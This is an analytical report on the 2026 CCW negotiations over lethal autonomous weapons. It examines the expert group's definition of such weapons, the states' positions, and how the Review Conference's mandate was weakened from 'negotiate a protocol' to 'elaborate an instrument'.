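On Friday afternoon the chair recorded "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded". The words "is capable of" apply to the rest of the sentence, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered but not adopted tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function, such as India's proposed "designed to". A design test would have let a manufacturer exclude a weapon from the category by declaring a different purpose. The capability test also partly meets Panama's objection, because a weapon that can kill remains covered when it only injures someone.

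Under the first sentence of sub-paragraph (a), a weapon can still be a LAWS if a human has programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the personnel must have determined such a group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they specify only a class of targets and the system selects which objects to attack.

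The exclusion resembles existing American policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Such weapons include certain "fire and forget" guided missiles.

Suppose a drone crew sees ten tanks on a road and sends a loitering munition against that column. The munition selects which of the ten to hit. On the chair's reading, the crew has determined a specific group, so the exclusion applies. The next day the crew sends an identical munition to a valley, set to attack any tank it finds there within six hours. The crew has specified only a class of target and an area. The munition both identifies which objects belong to that class and selects which one to strike, so it is a LAWS.

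The munitions in the two cases have the same capabilities, and the chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". Yet the paragraph's exclusion depends on what the crew did before a particular attack. One solution is to classify each use separately, so that the munition is a LAWS on the second day but not on the first. That works for rules about attacks, but works badly for rules about development, testing or legal review, which apply before there is any attack to examine. Capability is the only workable test for those rules, so the munition would have to count as a LAWS from the start.

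The column may also change before the munition arrives. If four tanks turn off the road and two fuel trucks join, the crew's decision no longer matches the vehicles on the road. Ireland had raised this problem on Monday, pointing out that an operator's assessment loses value the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. The chair's explanation also doesn't set a maximum size for a formation. A crew could identify an armoured brigade spread over a whole valley, which would bring the first case close to the second.

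Bangladesh wanted to prevent this by writing "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every target in the group. The chair said he had deliberately avoided that word order because it would make each member of the group an individual target and the word "group" superfluous. Under the adopted text, the munition may choose among the ten tanks, and the choice counts as the crew's.

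A working paper by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) suggests why the line is hard to draw. Sari describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. In the example, the crew narrows the pool to a column and the munition narrows it to one tank. A legal text can specify how far the humans must narrow the pool before they have "determined" the target, but paragraph 25 does so only through the word "specific".

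Sari's main criticism of the paragraph, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is that it leaves the boundaries of a weapon system unclear. On his reading, "functionally integrated" limited the category to components that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would fall outside it, because the battery can fire without that data. The chair maintained that "operating together" conveys the same meaning in simpler words. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system.

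The capability test adds to the difficulty. Sari argues that, read literally, it could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack, and might oblige states to review it as part of a weapon. Australia had told the group on Monday that it did not understand the text to cover systems that only supply a LAWS with information. The chair's recorded interpretation does not address whether such systems are covered. No delegation disputed that interpretation on Friday afternoon, which gives it some authority on the questions it covers, but the group left later negotiators to decide what counts as part of a networked weapon.

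### Turkey's "must" and the two recommendations

At the same session, Turkey put its interpretation of the draft on record. It listed paragraphs that used "must", including 31 and 32, which had contained prohibitions in the July draft. In its view, the word reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state already had them. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so it would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, not that treaty.

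Turkey also denied that accepting the wording amounted to recognising a rule of customary law. Customary law can bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined, and lawyers sometimes cite widely accepted texts as evidence of it, so this statement makes the report harder to use against Turkey. It also said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

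Turkey's statement does not settle the text's meaning for the other 127 parties, but its reading has some support in the drafting, because the chair had revised several paragraphs on Thursday to reflect differing national obligations. If other states adopt that reading, the change from "should" in earlier drafts to "must" will make the text sound stricter without requiring anything new.

In March, according to a United Nations transcript of that session, the chair had not planned to include recommendations, preferring to leave the way forward to the Review Conference. In the adopted report, the group recommends that the parties consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that they decide by consensus on possible modalities for its future work. Neither recommendation, as the chair presented them, mentions negotiations. Turkey called the qualifiers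 in the recommendations essential to its consent, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

### Reactions

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and acknowledged that every delegation had made difficult concessions. The United States called the outcome a collective success and particularly praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It probably welcomed the characterisation because the exclusion for human-selected targets closely follows US policy. But it also said that the group had run out of time on how IHL applies to these weapons and on when states should review modifications.

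Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" but the agreement on core elements "no minor feat". Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it saw as central and wanted them to remain under consideration. Panama spoke of very important gaps and added that nobody could interpret the non-binding elements as weakening existing law. Morales's headline in the Spanish newspaper Público, *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (killer robots without red lines), goes further than these governments did. The text still contains prohibitions, though mostly ones that IHL already implies.

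Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This is reasonable as a judgement about the text, since negotiators can restore missing provisions more easily than they can agree on a subject and structure from scratch. But under the consensus rule, the states that had those provisions removed could block their return. Russia welcomed the report that week and said in the same speech that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions.

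## The November 2026 Review Conference and the fight over legal force

The expert group's mandate ended with its September report, so the parties needed a new mandate when the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Julien Thöni, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, presided. The conference formally endorsed the group's elements, according to the Japanese newspaper article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The harder decision was what the group should do next, especially whether to negotiate a treaty.

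### Proposals for the next mandate

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a draft mandate for the group to negotiate a protocol and finish a draft of it by 2028. Magnus Løvold, a treaty advocate whose newsletter followed the closed meetings in unusual detail, called the proposed mandate a litmus test of the convention's credibility (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

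Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. They argued that the group should settle the remaining issues while negotiating instead of holding another round of discussions first. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also called for a one-year deadline.

The United Kingdom, France and Germany favoured negotiations that left the legal status of the result open. France and Germany had already taken that position in the 2025 statement by 42 states.

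The United States and Russia did the most to prevent a treaty mandate. The United States proposed a five-year mandate to produce a non-binding document, while Russia opposed negotiations of any kind and preferred continued discussion. India was not among the five states, including Russia and the United States, that voted against a call for negotiations at the UN in October.

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
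|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal nature open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

### Whether existing law is enough

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on these weapons, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians when armed forces use them properly. If so, a ban could remove a weapon more accurate than its replacement. The United States also argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification.

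The ICRC answered in its paper for the conference that the group had only reaffirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on the substance of prohibitions and limits. Governments can agree that an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and still disagree about whether a particular weapon can do so, and without a more specific rule, each government judges its own weapons. The ICRC therefore wanted negotiators to take up two bans, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. It noted that the second ban had wide support but was missing from the group's final text.

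The convention's history supports the ICRC's position here. The parties banned blinding lasers by name in 1995 even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and 111 states had joined the resulting protocol by May 2026. The comparison is limited because LAWS, unlike blinding lasers, have more than one purpose, but few treaty supporters now propose banning the whole category. The UN and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal for a treaty in August, and the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that the appeal did not seek a blanket ban.

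The American argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because the non-binding document would have been usable only about a year before a treaty took effect. Protocol V entered into force three years after its adoption. At the same pace, Schialer's protocol, if adopted in 2028, would have taken effect in 2031, the year in which the group would have reported on the American document. States could have begun using the first version of that document in 2030. The argument about revision is stronger, since amending a treaty requires a new agreement and then new ratifications. But a government can also abandon a non-binding document whenever its rules become inconvenient.

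### The observers and the missing agenda

The conference nearly failed to reach any of this. In September, Russia had accepted the group's rules of procedure on condition that no observer accused a state party of anything. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that in November Russia also wanted to confine observers to a single segment at the end of the day and have them speak "in a non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the president would have to stop the whole segment if any party complained of a breach.

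Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its status. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other members objected that one delegation would take over powers belonging to the president. The United Kingdom said that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected, although Russia could count on its support against a treaty.

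All 27 EU members are parties in their own right and could have kept criticising Russia. The conditions would have been worse for the ICRC and the campaign groups, because comments on a draft paragraph are of little use once delegations have finished discussing it.

The dispute had already stopped two smaller meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, which ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas. On 16 November Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

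The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. According to 日本時事新聞, they also dropped the introductory part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it, and did not formally review how the convention and its protocols are working. That review is one of the main reasons for holding these conferences, and the next conference is not due until 2031. The parties could still adopt a mandate without an agenda, as long as nobody objected to the mandate itself.

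### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states had supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed after that. Most of the changes were made in private, and Løvold, an advocate, gives the only detailed account of several of them.

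By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. Suggested changes included replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". With both changes, the group's task would have stayed much the same. The draft now described the future text as mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Supporters of a treaty would therefore have had to prove the need for each new rule before discussing its content.

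On Friday afternoon a new version proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". This kept the binding form but gave up some of the content, because a framework usually sets out general provisions and leaves the detailed rules for later. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know how such a protocol would fit into the CCW, which is itself a framework convention.

The word "framework" disappeared during the night, leaving a plain protocol. Treaty supporters then made a larger concession and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". The result no longer had to be a treaty, but a state that wanted something else would have had to argue for it. The next version dropped the presumption and left an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements", which still guaranteed some binding content.

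At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The text no longer guaranteed binding content. In return, treaty supporters got the word "negotiate", which is associated with treaties, and a commitment to include prohibitions, although a political declaration can contain prohibitions too.

Russia reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had disappeared. The words "prohibitions and restrictions" come almost unchanged from the title of the 1980 convention, so Russia was objecting to a description of the treaty's purpose. Without them, the group can fulfil its mandate with a document that contains no prohibition.

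In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni confirms that some countries objected to "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate". Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. If so, the majority could not have won Russia over by weakening the rest of the sentence, and its concessions earlier in the night mainly helped to bring in the United States. A Swissinfo report that the international lawyer Ziegler reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

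The loss of "protocol" matters more than the loss of "negotiate". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The group's 2021 mandate also used "elaborate". But the cybercrime committee was asked for a "convention", while the word here is "instrument", so Russia can truthfully say that it has never agreed to treaty negotiations.

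### What the group now has to do

Under the adopted mandate, the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them, according to 日本時事新聞, which draws on the version of the final document that UNODA published as adopted. The group is to examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing.

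The group's report must also recommend a legal nature and form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The 2023 mandate did not require this, so the group could finish its elements without discussing their legal force. Because the group adopts its report by consensus, a state that opposes a protocol can block that recommendation. The most likely way to avoid a deadlock is to list options, as the group did when it faced the same disagreement in 2018, 2019 and 2022.

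The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the report will go to their 2028 meeting. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, and the parties agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's small support unit. The parties could adopt a protocol before the 2031 Review Conference, since they adopted Protocol V at an annual meeting.

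Twenty days is a short time, given that the group had thirty for the elements alone and both treaty proposals included more than twenty. Its members start from an agreed text this time, but they must also take up what they cut from it in September.

The Swiss foreign ministry, in a press release that Ziegler reproduces, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Stop Killer Robots told AFP that the mandate was "watered-down". Before the conference, it had called any mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

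By that standard, the majority should have refused the text at 3.30 in the morning. But refusing it would have left the CCW with no group working on autonomous weapons and made it much easier to argue for starting again elsewhere. The Swiss description is fair if the comparison is with 2023, because drafting an instrument is a larger task than drafting parts of one. It is harder to defend if the comparison is with what most delegations had supported on Tuesday.

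### Seventy, 98 and 163

Advocates cite three figures for the majority, and each measures something different.

By 4 September 2026, more than 70 states supported the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. The count began with the 42-state statement. A government could be undecided about legal force and still join, as long as it was willing to negotiate from the text.

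The figure of 98 is Stop Killer Robots' own count, published halfway through the Review Conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is the figure most relevant to the dispute in Geneva. Swissinfo also reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken for negotiations on a binding ban. The count does not show how many of the 98 would have accepted a particular deadline or list of prohibitions, and only about a dozen states backed the one-year plan.

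On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. UN members outside the CCW can also vote in the committee. The resolution did not ask for a binding instrument, so many governments that voted for it could have accepted a non-binding declaration.

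The vote is better evidence of a trend. The Assembly's 2025 resolution asked the parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and 156 states supported it in committee. A year later, a stronger request received seven more votes.

### A treaty inside or outside the convention

Thöni presented the outcome as the start of work on an international instrument. He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which are allowed but can be regulated. This two-tier approach could still lead to a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, also considered a treaty possible. The mandate does not rule one out, but Russia and the United States would have to change their positions or decide not to block it.

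Under Article 8 of the convention, the majority can also ask for a conference to negotiate a protocol without waiting for the group. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts the required number at 65 of the 128 parties, well below the campaign's count of 98, and adds that non-parties could attend. Russia could not stop the conference from meeting, but it could probably still block a protocol, because by custom the parties would adopt one by consensus.

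Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, told Norwegian radio that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal restrictions in the CCW, and urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process".

Her models were the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In both cases, governments dissatisfied with the CCW negotiated outside it with whoever was willing. The Third Review Conference in 2006 ended without a protocol on anti-vehicle mines after five years of work, as Austria complained in a United Nations summary record. It also ended without a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway then invited interested states to Oslo, and they had a treaty banning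 the weapons within two years.

China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. 日本時事新聞 points out that a similar result would bind Japan to the rules while leaving the weapons of China, North Korea and Russia outside them. In 2024 the Japanese government said that it wanted "effective rules" involving the states with advanced technology, not legally binding provisions. The worry is real, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, have left the mine ban treaty since the end of 2025.

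The same objection applies to a CCW protocol, however, since Russia would not have to join that either. The advantage of Geneva is that the military powers may help write rules they can accept, as they did to some extent in September. States that went elsewhere could take the September text and restore the prohibitions that Russia and the United States had resisted. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but fewer of the states building the weapons would join it.
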